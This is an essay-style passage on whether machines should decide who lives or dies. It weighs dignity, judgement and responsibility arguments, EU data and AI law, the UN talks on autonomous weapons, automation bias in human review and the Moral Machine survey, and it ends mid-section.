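Heyns adds that a human attacker may relent. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. The law tells soldiers when they may kill, but they still decide whether to do it, and an autonomous weapon removes that second check. Heyns also reports the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that the laws of war implicitly require a person to deliberate before using lethal force. In Asaro's view, nobody therefore has the authority to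 kill without deliberating, and people can't delegate to a machine an authority they don't have.

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* prefers this argument to the common complaint that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians. Engineers might fix that fault, and the complaint also suggests that machines may kill soldiers freely as long as they spare civilians.

The best reply to the dignity argument is that soldiers already kill people they have never considered. A gun crew shelling a position 20 kilometres away doesn't know who is there, and nobody there can beg for mercy. If that is compatible with dignity, it is hard to see why using a machine that identified its target more carefully would violate it. If it isn't, the argument applies to artillery as much as to robots. Sharkey (2018) names Birnbacher, Pop and Saxton among the critics who doubt that an appeal to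 dignity is enough to make the case against these weapons. According to *Non conscious on conscious violence*, the objection in some versions of the argument is that a machine reduces people to data points, but a list of map coordinates also does this.

Defenders can answer that an officer ordered the shelling of that position at that moment, knowing roughly what was happening, whereas a programmer decides months earlier about circumstances she can only imagine. This is a real difference, but it concerns when a person decides, not what the machine understands. Heyns seems to accept this, since he would allow some autonomy in weapons under "meaningful human control", which requires a person to understand what a system does, be able to influence it and answer for it.

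Heyns thinks self-driving cars are very different from weapons, because engineers design cars to avoid harm and weapons to inflict it. But his objection to deciding in advance is hard to limit to weapons. He compares programming a weapon to passing a mandatory death penalty law, and to the German law on hijacked aircraft. In each case, somebody decides in the abstract that a category of people may die. The German Ethics Commission had the same worry about crash software.

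### The judgement argument

The writer Kenan Malik made a broader case in a column for the *Observer* in May 2020, when hospitals were starting to use AI on Covid patients. Malik (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. "Reckoning" is calculating and recognising patterns. "Judgment" is deliberation by someone with an ethical commitment to the real people and things she is thinking about. Applied to life-and-death decisions, the argument is:

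1. Deciding who lives takes judgement, and judgement requires caring about the people affected.
2. Machines can reckon, but they don't care about anything.
3. So machines shouldn't decide who lives.

Malik's example is triage, which means ranking patients when there is not enough treatment for all. He argues that an algorithm may detect patterns that doctors miss, but it has no commitment to the patients. He admits that people often judge badly, and claims only that they are capable of judgement. His objection would therefore apply even to more accurate software.

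Susienka argues along the same lines. She grants that AI might one day give accurate and unbiased results, but thinks what she calls recognition respect would still be missing. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for someone's life-saving treatment, she argues, that person deserves a decision-maker who bears the moral weight of the choice.

The obvious reply is that people can use their judgement to write the rule and leave only the reckoning to the machine. Malik points out that even with perfect data on infections, ministers deciding whether to reopen schools would have to weigh illness against lost education. He is right, but once they had chosen the weights, a computer could apply them. Engineers divide the work the same way when they set a cost function.

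The strength of this reply depends on how much time there is to decide. A rule written in advance leaves out whatever its writers didn't foresee. A judge passing sentence has weeks to notice such omissions, which is one reason why, as Heyns says, many people consider mandatory death sentences a violation of the right to life. A driver in a skid has about a second and acts by reflex, so in a crash there is usually no judgment at all unless it was made in advance.

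### The responsibility argument

Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, traces the worry about responsibility gaps to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias on machines that learn. Robert Sparrow turned it into an argument against autonomous weapons in 2007. Put together, their reasoning is:

1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they had some control over it.
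2. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its makers nor its users control, and blaming the machine makes no sense.
3. So such a machine may kill someone when nobody is fairly to blame.
4. Killing in war is just only if somebody can answer for it.
5. So armies shouldn't let such machines kill.

Matthias left open whether society should accept harms that nobody answers for or do without the machines. Sparrow's claim about just war rules out the first option for armies, but it doesn't apply to cars. Extending the argument to traffic would require the much stronger claim that nobody may impose a deadly risk unless someone will be to blame for each death. Perhaps nobody is to blame when a careful driver's tyre bursts and she hits a cyclist, yet no country bans driving for that reason.

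There is also a good reply to the claim about control. Sven Nyholm, one of several philosophers whom Danaher cites, argues that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct without controlling each action, just as they can be for people they supervise. A carmaker that expects its cars to kill about 50 people a year can be responsible for choosing to release them, even if no engineer could have predicted any particular crash.

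Danaher cites the European Commission expert group's 2020 report, which lists five possible responsibility gaps. After a death, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame or nobody to pay compensation. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody who tries to take responsibility. Compulsory insurance can compensate victims without blaming anyone, and a law can require companies to investigate crashes and publish the results. The blame gap is the hardest to fill. Daniel Tigard argues that if nobody deserves blame, its absence isn't a gap. That seems right for pure accidents, but less so when a company chose to sell a product whose behaviour it knew it couldn't predict.

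### Danaher's case for welcoming some gaps

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are good, because certain choices seriously harm the people who have to make them. Nearly everyone else in this debate treats such gaps as a loss.

Danaher calls these choices tragic, meaning that two obligations conflict and meeting one doesn't cancel the other. His example is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. Following the philosophers Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman, he thinks that whichever patient she saves, she still has an unmet obligation to the other. He would disagree with anyone who said that she can't have a duty to save both because that is impossible, or that the matter is settled because whoever would gain more years of healthy life has the stronger claim.

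Danaher explains this with two everyday examples. If a man believes he got married on a Friday and then learns that the date was a Saturday, he drops the false belief. If he has to choose between a holiday in Aruba and a summer in New York, choosing Aruba doesn't stop him wanting New York. A duty to the patient who dies persists in the same way. Danaher expects such conflicts to be common because values such as freedom and welfare have no obvious common scale, and because each person is unique, so saving one doesn't make up for losing another. People who doubt both claims may still be unsure enough to feel torn.

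According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways, each with a price:

- **Illusion.** They persuade themselves that there was no real conflict. This lets them get on with their lives, but it rewards ignorance and tends to collapse when someone points out the facts.
- **Delegation.** They let someone else decide, as two farmers who can't agree how to divide a field might go to an arbitrator. This can move the distress to another person. Facebook's content moderators look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. People who always delegate may also lose the ability to make moral decisions.
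- **Taking responsibility.** They decide and live with the result. This is honest and builds character, but it brings guilt, and it invites others to punish them for a choice that had no right answer.

Delegating a decision to a machine spares the doctor distress without passing it to someone else because, as far as anyone can tell, machines don't suffer. But this works only if people accept that no one is responsible for the outcome. If a hospital lets software choose between two patients and an inquiry then holds the doctor responsible for the choice, delegating it has not spared her.

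Danaher limits his claim to tragic choices, and to systems that are reliable and take account of the values in conflict. He also requires that people still make enough moral decisions themselves to stay in practice. He says the argument would fail for any future machine that could feel distress.

Danaher then answers four objections. One is that a lottery would spare the doctor just as well. Danaher agrees when the claims are evenly balanced, but a health service dividing money among hospitals has to weigh many unequal claims, and a lottery can't do that. Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for it. Danaher replies that someone can be right to appoint an arbitrator even if the ruling turns out badly, and that if nobody deserved blame for a tragic choice before it was delegated, the person who delegates it has no blame to keep.

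Another objection is that companies will call their choices tragic to escape liability. Critics have accused Facebook of something similar, because it blamed a complex algorithm for antisemitic advertising categories that earned it money. Danaher wants open debate before anyone delegates a tragic choice, and public insurance funds for people who are harmed. The last objection is that programming a machine makes the trade-offs explicit, which adds to the burden. Danaher concedes that this can happen, but says designers could deliberately build systems that hide how they weigh competing claims.

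This is the weakest part of Danaher's case. If a car kills a child, such a system spares the engineers by keeping her parents from learning why. It could also stop anyone from noticing that the software regularly leaves cyclists too little room. Danaher says much of the benefit comes from no longer expecting people to take responsibility in advance, yet his conditions require somebody to keep checking that the system is reliable. A narrower version of his argument is more convincing. A doctor who follows an agreed rule for ventilators shouldn't have to carry the blame for each death, but the people who wrote the rule should still have to defend it and correct it.

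Susienka's argument counts against even the narrower version, because Susienka treats the burden Danaher wants to lift from doctors as something they owe the patient. But the doctor's guilt does nothing for the patient. She can reasonably ask that somebody listen to her, notice if the rule doesn't fit her case and explain the decision, and a doctor can do all of this without feeling like a killer.

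### The argument from results

The strongest objection to reserving life-and-death decisions for people is that if a machine would make fewer fatal mistakes, banning it may kill some of the people the ban is meant to respect. Heyns takes this objection seriously. He says that human compliance with the laws of war is "appallingly low", and he reports the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that machines could save civilians because they don't act out of fear, exhaustion or revenge. A civilian who had to choose before a battle, knowing only the two error rates, would choose the machine if its rate were lower.

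Heyns would forbid fully autonomous weapons even if they saved lives. He argues that the right to life protects a dignified life, not just biological survival, so saving more people can't outweigh the loss of dignity. This is hard to accept on behalf of the civilians who would die because of the ban, since few of them would rather be killed by a soldier than spared by a robot.

Heyns's remarks about mercy give him a better answer. Suppose soldiers in a campaign could lawfully kill 1,000 enemy fighters but spare 100 of them, and also kill 80 civilians by mistake. Machines that attack every lawful target kill all 1,000 fighters but only 30 civilians, so total deaths rise from 980 to 1,030. These numbers are invented, and engineers might program the machines to hold fire too, but the example shows that a more accurate weapon can still kill more people. Heyns also fears that societies whose machines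 do the killing will try less hard to avoid wars, an effect that no comparison of single attacks could detect.

These arguments give little reason to oppose self-driving cars. A car isn't trying to hit anyone, so there are no lawful targets it could choose to spare, and drivers who make fewer mistakes kill fewer people. If self-driving cars really are safer, banning them because they can't understand death would mean more people die, and anyone who supports a ban has to explain why a driver's understanding is worth more than those lives.

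Linda Eggert, a philosopher at Stanford University, has been working on whether any reason of this kind could be good enough. Schmidt Sciences, which funds the project, describes it as a study of what people lose morally when they eliminate human decision-makers, and whether there is a right against algorithmic decisions in some contexts. In Schmidt Sciences' interview *Community Perspective*, Eggert outlines two ways to justify a right to a human decision. Human decisions might have good effects, such as making officials accountable and letting people argue their own case. Or people might simply be the kind of beings about whom only another person should make certain decisions. A better machine could undermine the first justification but not the second.

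Eggert says that some things, such as self-government and writing wedding vows, may be worth doing ourselves even if AI would do them better. Vows matter partly because they are the couple's own words. A person in the path of a skidding car has no similar interest in who applies the brakes, but a patient may have one in who decides whether to continue her treatment, because that decision involves her wishes and she can take part in it.

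### Whom people blame

People don't seem to find it that difficult to blame someone when a machine kills, although the responsibility argument implies that there will be nobody to blame. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues gave 5,904 people in the United States short stories to judge, about events including crashes, biased hiring decisions and camera surveillance. They randomly assigned each participant to stories in which either a machine or a person acted, and kept everything else the same. Between 150 and 200 people read each version.

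The main finding was that participants judged machines by the harm they did, but people by both harm and intention. Participants also tended to see people's actions as either quite deliberate or hardly deliberate at all, while their views of how deliberately machines acted varied less. So they excused people more readily for accidents, and machines more readily for harm that looked intentional. In the story about a self-driving car, they were more forgiving of a human driver than of the car. They were generally harsher on machines for physical harm and on people for unfairness.

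A carmaker should therefore expect more blame than a human driver for the same accidental death, and that blame could turn the public against cars that are safer overall. In other stories, when AI did the work, responsibility moved up the chain of command, towards whoever had delegated the work.

These reactions were to imaginary events and all came from one country. Not every result in this field has held up, either. In an earlier study about a runaway mine train, people blamed a repairman for diverting the train towards one miner to save four, but blamed a robot for not diverting it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The experiments also do not show whether people are right to assign blame as they do.

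In real cases, the opposite may happen. Danaher describes the "moral crumple zone", an idea Madeline Clare Elish developed in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the companies that designed and control it.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a backup driver at the wheel. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault for not watching the road, but Uber had chosen a safety system that relied on one person staying alert for hours in a car that usually drove itself.

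The two findings are compatible because readers of a short story know who delegated what, whereas after a real crash the company holds the records and the operator is the person on the video. A rule that a human must approve a machine's decisions therefore creates a scapegoat without adding real control if the human has too little time or information to disagree.

### Who should set the limits

In his book *Robot Rules*, Turner treats which decisions AI may take as a question for society as a whole. He proposes a forum where the public, companies and experts from different fields would discuss it. To put the results into practice, he suggests common professional regulation and training for engineers who design AI, and a code, similar to a driving licence, for members of the public who use it.

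Turner cites the British committee of inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology as one precedent. In 1984 it recommended that researchers should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament later made this the law. People who disagreed about the moral status of embryos could still agree on a limit that was easy to check, without having to believe that this status changes on the fourteenth day. A limit on machine decisions might work in the same way.

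A public forum would fit the views of Eggert, who objects to describing AI's role as inevitable and wants citizens to decide what AI is used for. A forum works best when the people at risk can take part. Cyclists and patients can send representatives, but the people a country's autonomous weapons would kill are mostly foreigners. Participants also need some idea of what they are looking for.

### Testing four possible marks

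A criterion for decisions that machines should never make should cover the cases that trouble people without ruling out harmless machines. Four candidates come up repeatedly: the decision is irreversible, somebody intends a death, the person at risk hasn't consented, or a human would have time to review the decision. The table applies them to a car that brakes by itself, an airbag, a weapon that picks its own human targets, and hospital software that can take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another.

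| | Braking car | Airbag | Weapon | Ventilator software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the result be irreversible? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does anyone intend a death? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Has the person at risk consented? | Passengers have, others haven't | Usually | No | Rarely |
| Is there time for human review? | No | No | Usually | Usually |

The argument that machines should never make irreversible decisions rules out too much. Airbags have killed small children sitting in front of them, but nobody thinks a person should decide when they inflate. Leaving a decision to people also doesn't make its results reversible. Irreversibility shows at most that a decision deserves care.

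A test based on **intention to kill** rules out only the weapon, which explains why Heyns could object to autonomous weapons without objecting to cars. The intention belongs to the people who deploy the weapon, so the test doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. But it permits the ventilator software, because the hospital doesn't want the first patient to die and would be glad if she recovered without the ventilator. Many people would still want a doctor to make that decision.

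**Lack of consent** can't be enough to forbid delegating a decision to a machine, because people also endanger others without their consent. Pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk from human drivers, and enemy soldiers don't consent to being shot by other soldiers. Consent can still make delegation more acceptable, for instance if patients agreed to a ventilator rule before any of them fell ill.

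**Time for review** is the most useful criterion. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, too fast for a person to approve. A car that needed a person's approval for each emergency stop would lose the advantage of its faster reactions. A doctor usually has time to examine both patients before a ventilator is reassigned, and an officer has time to check the target before most attacks.

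People can manipulate this test by removing the time on purpose. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, warns that ethics is disappearing from war as AI becomes basic military infrastructure and violence happens at machine speed. An army could build a weapon too fast for anyone to supervise and then say that supervision is impossible. The time pressure in a car crash is different, since a child can run into the road in front of any vehicle. The test should therefore be based on the time the situation allows rather than the time a particular machine leaves.

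Human review can also be worthless. Danaher cites research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation to save effort. A doctor who approves every suggestion does not improve the decisions, though she can be blamed for them. For her review to be useful, she needs time to examine the case, information that the software may lack, and the authority to say no. Even then, her choices may save fewer people. If the software's choices would save 60 patients out of 100 and hers would save 57, three more patients would die if she decided. That loss may be acceptable for a decision in which patients can be heard, but a loss of 20 would be much harder to justify.

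No single mark is enough, but two work well together. If a decision is likely to lead to someone's death and there is time for a person to consider it properly, a person should make it. If the aim is to kill, a lack of time doesn't justify leaving the decision to a machine, because the army can choose not to send the weapon. These rules would forbid the weapon in the table, keep a doctor in charge of the ventilator, and let the airbag and the brakes work automatically.

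Some weapons would remain in dispute. Heyns describes one that enters a building to kill a single commander whom a person has identified, and spares the civilians inside. He thinks this might count as meaningful human control if the weapon has to strike soon after release and can't leave the building. But he would consider banning even this weapon if armies were likely to misuse it elsewhere, as he would landmines, which can also be used lawfully in some cases.

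A self-driving car has to choose its own path in an emergency because nobody else can do it in time. But engineers and regulators have years to decide how much a cyclist's safety should count against a passenger's, so on this view they shouldn't leave that decision to whatever weights a trained network happens to learn.

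## Where law and treaties already reserve decisions for humans

The EU's main data protection law and its AI Act both restrict what software may decide about people on its own, but neither contains a general ban on machines making life-and-death decisions. No treaty bans autonomous weapons outright, though some governments have made narrower promises about weapons. For most of these rules, the hard part is defining how much a person must do before a decision counts as theirs.

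### Automated decisions about individuals

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the EU's data protection regulators, acting as the Article 29 Working Party, interpret this right as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. They list access to health services among the matters that may be significant enough.

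A company or public body may still leave such a decision to software in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Even then, she must be able to get a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result. The regulators accept that volume alone can make automation necessary, for example when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job.

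Article 22 would almost certainly cover hospital software that reassigned ventilators without a doctor's involvement. Because the software would use health data, the hospital would need either the patients' explicit consent or a law that served a substantial public interest. A contract wouldn't be enough. A parliament could pass such a law if it was proportionate and let patients challenge the decision. But a patient can't contest the loss of a ventilator after she has died, so the challenge would have to come before the software acted, which in practice means that a person would review the decision first.

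The regulators also anticipated that companies would try to avoid the rule by adding a token human. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated. A real reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its methods only in broad terms and kept the factors and their weights secret.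 It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The court disagreed. The German judges who referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The court held that calculating a score with such a "determining role" is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the rule would be easy to get around. SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

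The same reasoning could apply in a hospital. Suppose software gives each patient a survival score and doctors withdraw treatment from nearly everyone below a certain number. Even if a doctor signs every form, the score may legally count as the decision. The hospital would then have to satisfy one of the exceptions or change how its doctors use the score.

The EU may amend the GDPR soon. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October 2026 that member states had agreed on a negotiating position, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed on its own. Article 22 applies as it stands until the talks finish.

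### The AI Act's bans and its duty of oversight

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI even under human supervision, but none of the bans concerns a machine deciding who lives. They include manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. These bans have applied since February 2025. An amending law, which the EU adopted on 29 June 2026, also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026.

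The Act instead classes many dangerous uses as "high-risk" and regulates them. The high-risk list includes software that dispatches ambulances or ranks patients in emergency care. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias.

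Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each result, except when a system identifies people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Two people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities. A hospital's triage software therefore faces a looser rule than a face-recognition camera, although a mistake by either could ruin someone's life and a triage mistake could kill someone. Lawmakers may have made this distinction because they had seen false matches lead to wrongful arrests, and because delays in an emergency department are themselves dangerous.

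The duty of oversight in Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the amending law postponed it, so in late 2026 it doesn't yet bind anyone. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the final dates, which match those in Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026), written while lawmakers were still negotiating. Stand-alone systems, such as emergency triage software, have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

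Even then, it won't apply directly to self-driving cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle laws, which already forbid cars from weighing people by their personal characteristics. The European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle laws. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

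Governments negotiate rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where.

The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need additional rules. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed the subject for more than ten years, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

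In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on "elements" for a future instrument, without saying whether it should be binding. The group's chair summarised them at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control to ensure they are used lawfully, and measures on accountability. Users must also be able to understand a weapon's likely effects.

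An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), would forbid using autonomous weapons to attack civilians and direct states not to acquire any that could not be used lawfully. These provisions mostly confirm existing law, since attacking civilians is already a war crime. The draft's call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" could change the law more, depending on what the phrase means.

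Governments disagree about how much human control to require. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate says that the agreed wording creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control matters, but that each state should choose its own form of it. A requirement can't reserve any particular decision for a person if every army may interpret it for itself. Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made fundamental changes at the last minute.

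The convention's five-yearly review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for it to start a one-year negotiation of a binding protocol. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had formally proposed binding rules. About 100 countries supported them, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, describes delegates arguing over a few words until after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

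The parties compromised by giving the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The group may recommend a binding protocol, but the parties don't have to accept one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations.

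States that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. They would not need other states' consent, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. If the main military powers stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it might still make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the armies most able to build them.

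The ICRC has the clearest proposal for what to reserve. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude a house that soldiers happen to be using. Laurent Gisel, who leads its weapons unit, explained the reasons in an AFP interview, republished by Head Topics as *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. He said that weapons aimed at people reduce them to data, a version of the dignity argument. He also said that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires. Attacking him would then be illegal, but the weapon may not detect the change.

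Gisel is much less worried about systems that defend warships against missiles. Sailors supervise these systems but do not approve each shot, because the missiles arrive too fast. The ICRC's position therefore fits the test of whether a person has time to review the decision, but it also considers the target. The right to a human decision does not apply to missiles, and there are usually few civilians nearby at sea.

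### The American directive and the dispute with Anthropic

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander who decides to release a weapon in a particular area for a particular hour may have exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

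The directive relies mainly on review before anyone uses the weapon. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect occupied ships and bases from attacks too fast for an operator to handle, provided they don't select people as targets. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy and not an act of Congress, the department can rewrite it.

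This last point lay behind a dispute in February 2026 between the department and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted that it must be able to use the models for all lawful purposes and that no company would dictate its operational decisions. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in March.

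Elected governments have a much better claim than a software company to decide how a country defends itself. But "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit where the law doesn't forbid the weapon, and a supplier is entitled to say that its product isn't fit for a particular use. Amodei's objection was narrower than Heyns's because it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, whereas Heyns would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

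### Nuclear weapons

The clearest promise to reserve a decision for humans concerns the use of nuclear weapons. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. This was a political statement without inspections, and neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping its word.

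The statement covers only the decision to launch. In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States had gone further, promising to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. The difference matters because a leader who believes missiles are coming may have only minutes to respond. If software has detected the attack, classified it as real and recommended a response, she might give the order herself but have no way to question the facts behind it.

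### When the human in the loop adds nothing

Engineers say a system has a "human in the loop" if it waits for a person's approval. The phrase describes the person's place in the process, but not whether she has any influence on the result.

Human review can fail when the reviewer has too little time. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. If the officer's account is accurate, his review would fail the EU regulators' test for real human involvement, though that test doesn't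 apply to armies.

Reviewers who aren't in a hurry also defer to machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

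| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group missed more than half of the system's mistakes. The least experienced group also rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions. If software is right 70 per cent of the time, as in the set of 40, a reviewer who performed like the least experienced group would be right about 62 per cent of the time (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8), which is worse than the software alone. A reviewer who performed like the most experienced group would be right about 71 per cent of the time, barely better than the software.

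The study was small, with only five radiologists in the most experienced group, and no hospital would buy software that was wrong so often. But rarer mistakes might be harder to catch, because a reviewer who sees one mistake in a thousand cases gets little practice at noticing them.

Agreeing often with the machine doesn't make someone a bad reviewer. If software is right 99 times out of 100, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent of its decisions. The court in the SCHUFA case did treat agreement as evidence of who was really deciding, because SCHUFA's customers refused nearly everyone with a low score. A better test of a reviewer is to add cases with known errors and count how many she catches. Airports do this with their baggage scanners, by projecting images of weapons into harmless bags. A hospital could use simulated patients, and an army could run the test during exercises.

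Such a test can also show that the reviewer isn't worth keeping. If doctors catch 5 per cent of a triage system's errors and wrongly overrule it as often as they correct it, their approval mainly gives the hospital someone to blame. The hospital could give them more time and better information, or have them decide before they see the software's answer. If none of this works, the hospital should admit that the software is deciding and ask whether the law allows that.

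### Control over a car has to come earlier

Nobody can review a self-driving car's choice in a crash before the car acts. At 50 km/h, a car covers 28 metres in the two seconds that a remote operator might need to check a video feed and approve a manoeuvre. The braking car in the earlier example stopped within about 16 metres, so it would have stopped or hit someone before the operator answered. Having that operator would still satisfy a rule that a human must be in the loop.

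A self-driving car is closer to the warship's missile defence than to the hospital. People decide in advance what the missile defence may do, test it, choose where to switch it on, and watch for faults. For a car, engineers and regulators would examine how the planner treats a cyclist, a passenger and a child in thousands of simulated situations before approving the software. They need the power to change the planner's weights or keep the software off the road, and someone has to answer for the version they approve.

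They can still fail in the same way as the radiologists. A manufacturer may update its software every few weeks, and a regulator who sees a good overall safety score each time will get used to approving the updates. The test with known errors would work here too. An inspectorate could occasionally give its reviewers a version with a deliberate flaw, such as detecting small children ten metres later than adults, and see whether anyone stops it.

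## Whether public opinion can settle who should be spared

Somebody has to set a self-driving car's priorities before it goes on the road, and philosophers don't agree on what those priorities should be. One option is to ask the public. The largest attempt so far is the Moral Machine, a website where volunteers chose whom a car should spare in imaginary brake failures.

### What the Moral Machine measured

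The site opened in June 2016. By the end of 2017, Awad and colleagues had collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each scenario had two possible outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved. People or animals were certain to die in either case, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

The scenarios varied nine factors. The characters could be humans or pets, many or few, young or old, female or male, fit or overweight, of high or low status, in the car or on foot, and crossing legally or illegally. The ninth factor was whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Each session had 13 scenarios, with two for each of six of these factors and one generated completely at random.

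Awad and colleagues separated the factors by calculating an "average marginal component effect" for each, which is the difference that one feature makes to a character's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else that varied. For age it was 0.49, so the chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for younger characters than for older ones. The age scenarios always set younger characters against older ones, so the two chances add up to 100 per cent. Visitors therefore spared the younger side about 74.5 per cent of the time and the older side about 25.5 per cent.

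The effect of age would be 0.49 if 49 per cent of visitors always spared the younger side and the rest ignored age, but also if every visitor spared the younger side about three times in four, so it doesn't show that 49 per cent of people want cars to favour the young. The effect also depends on the choice of scenarios. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues estimate that giving equal weight to cases with the same kind of character on both sides would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species.

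The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. When characters appeared alone, visitors spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult, and a criminal less often than a dog.

### Whose preferences they were

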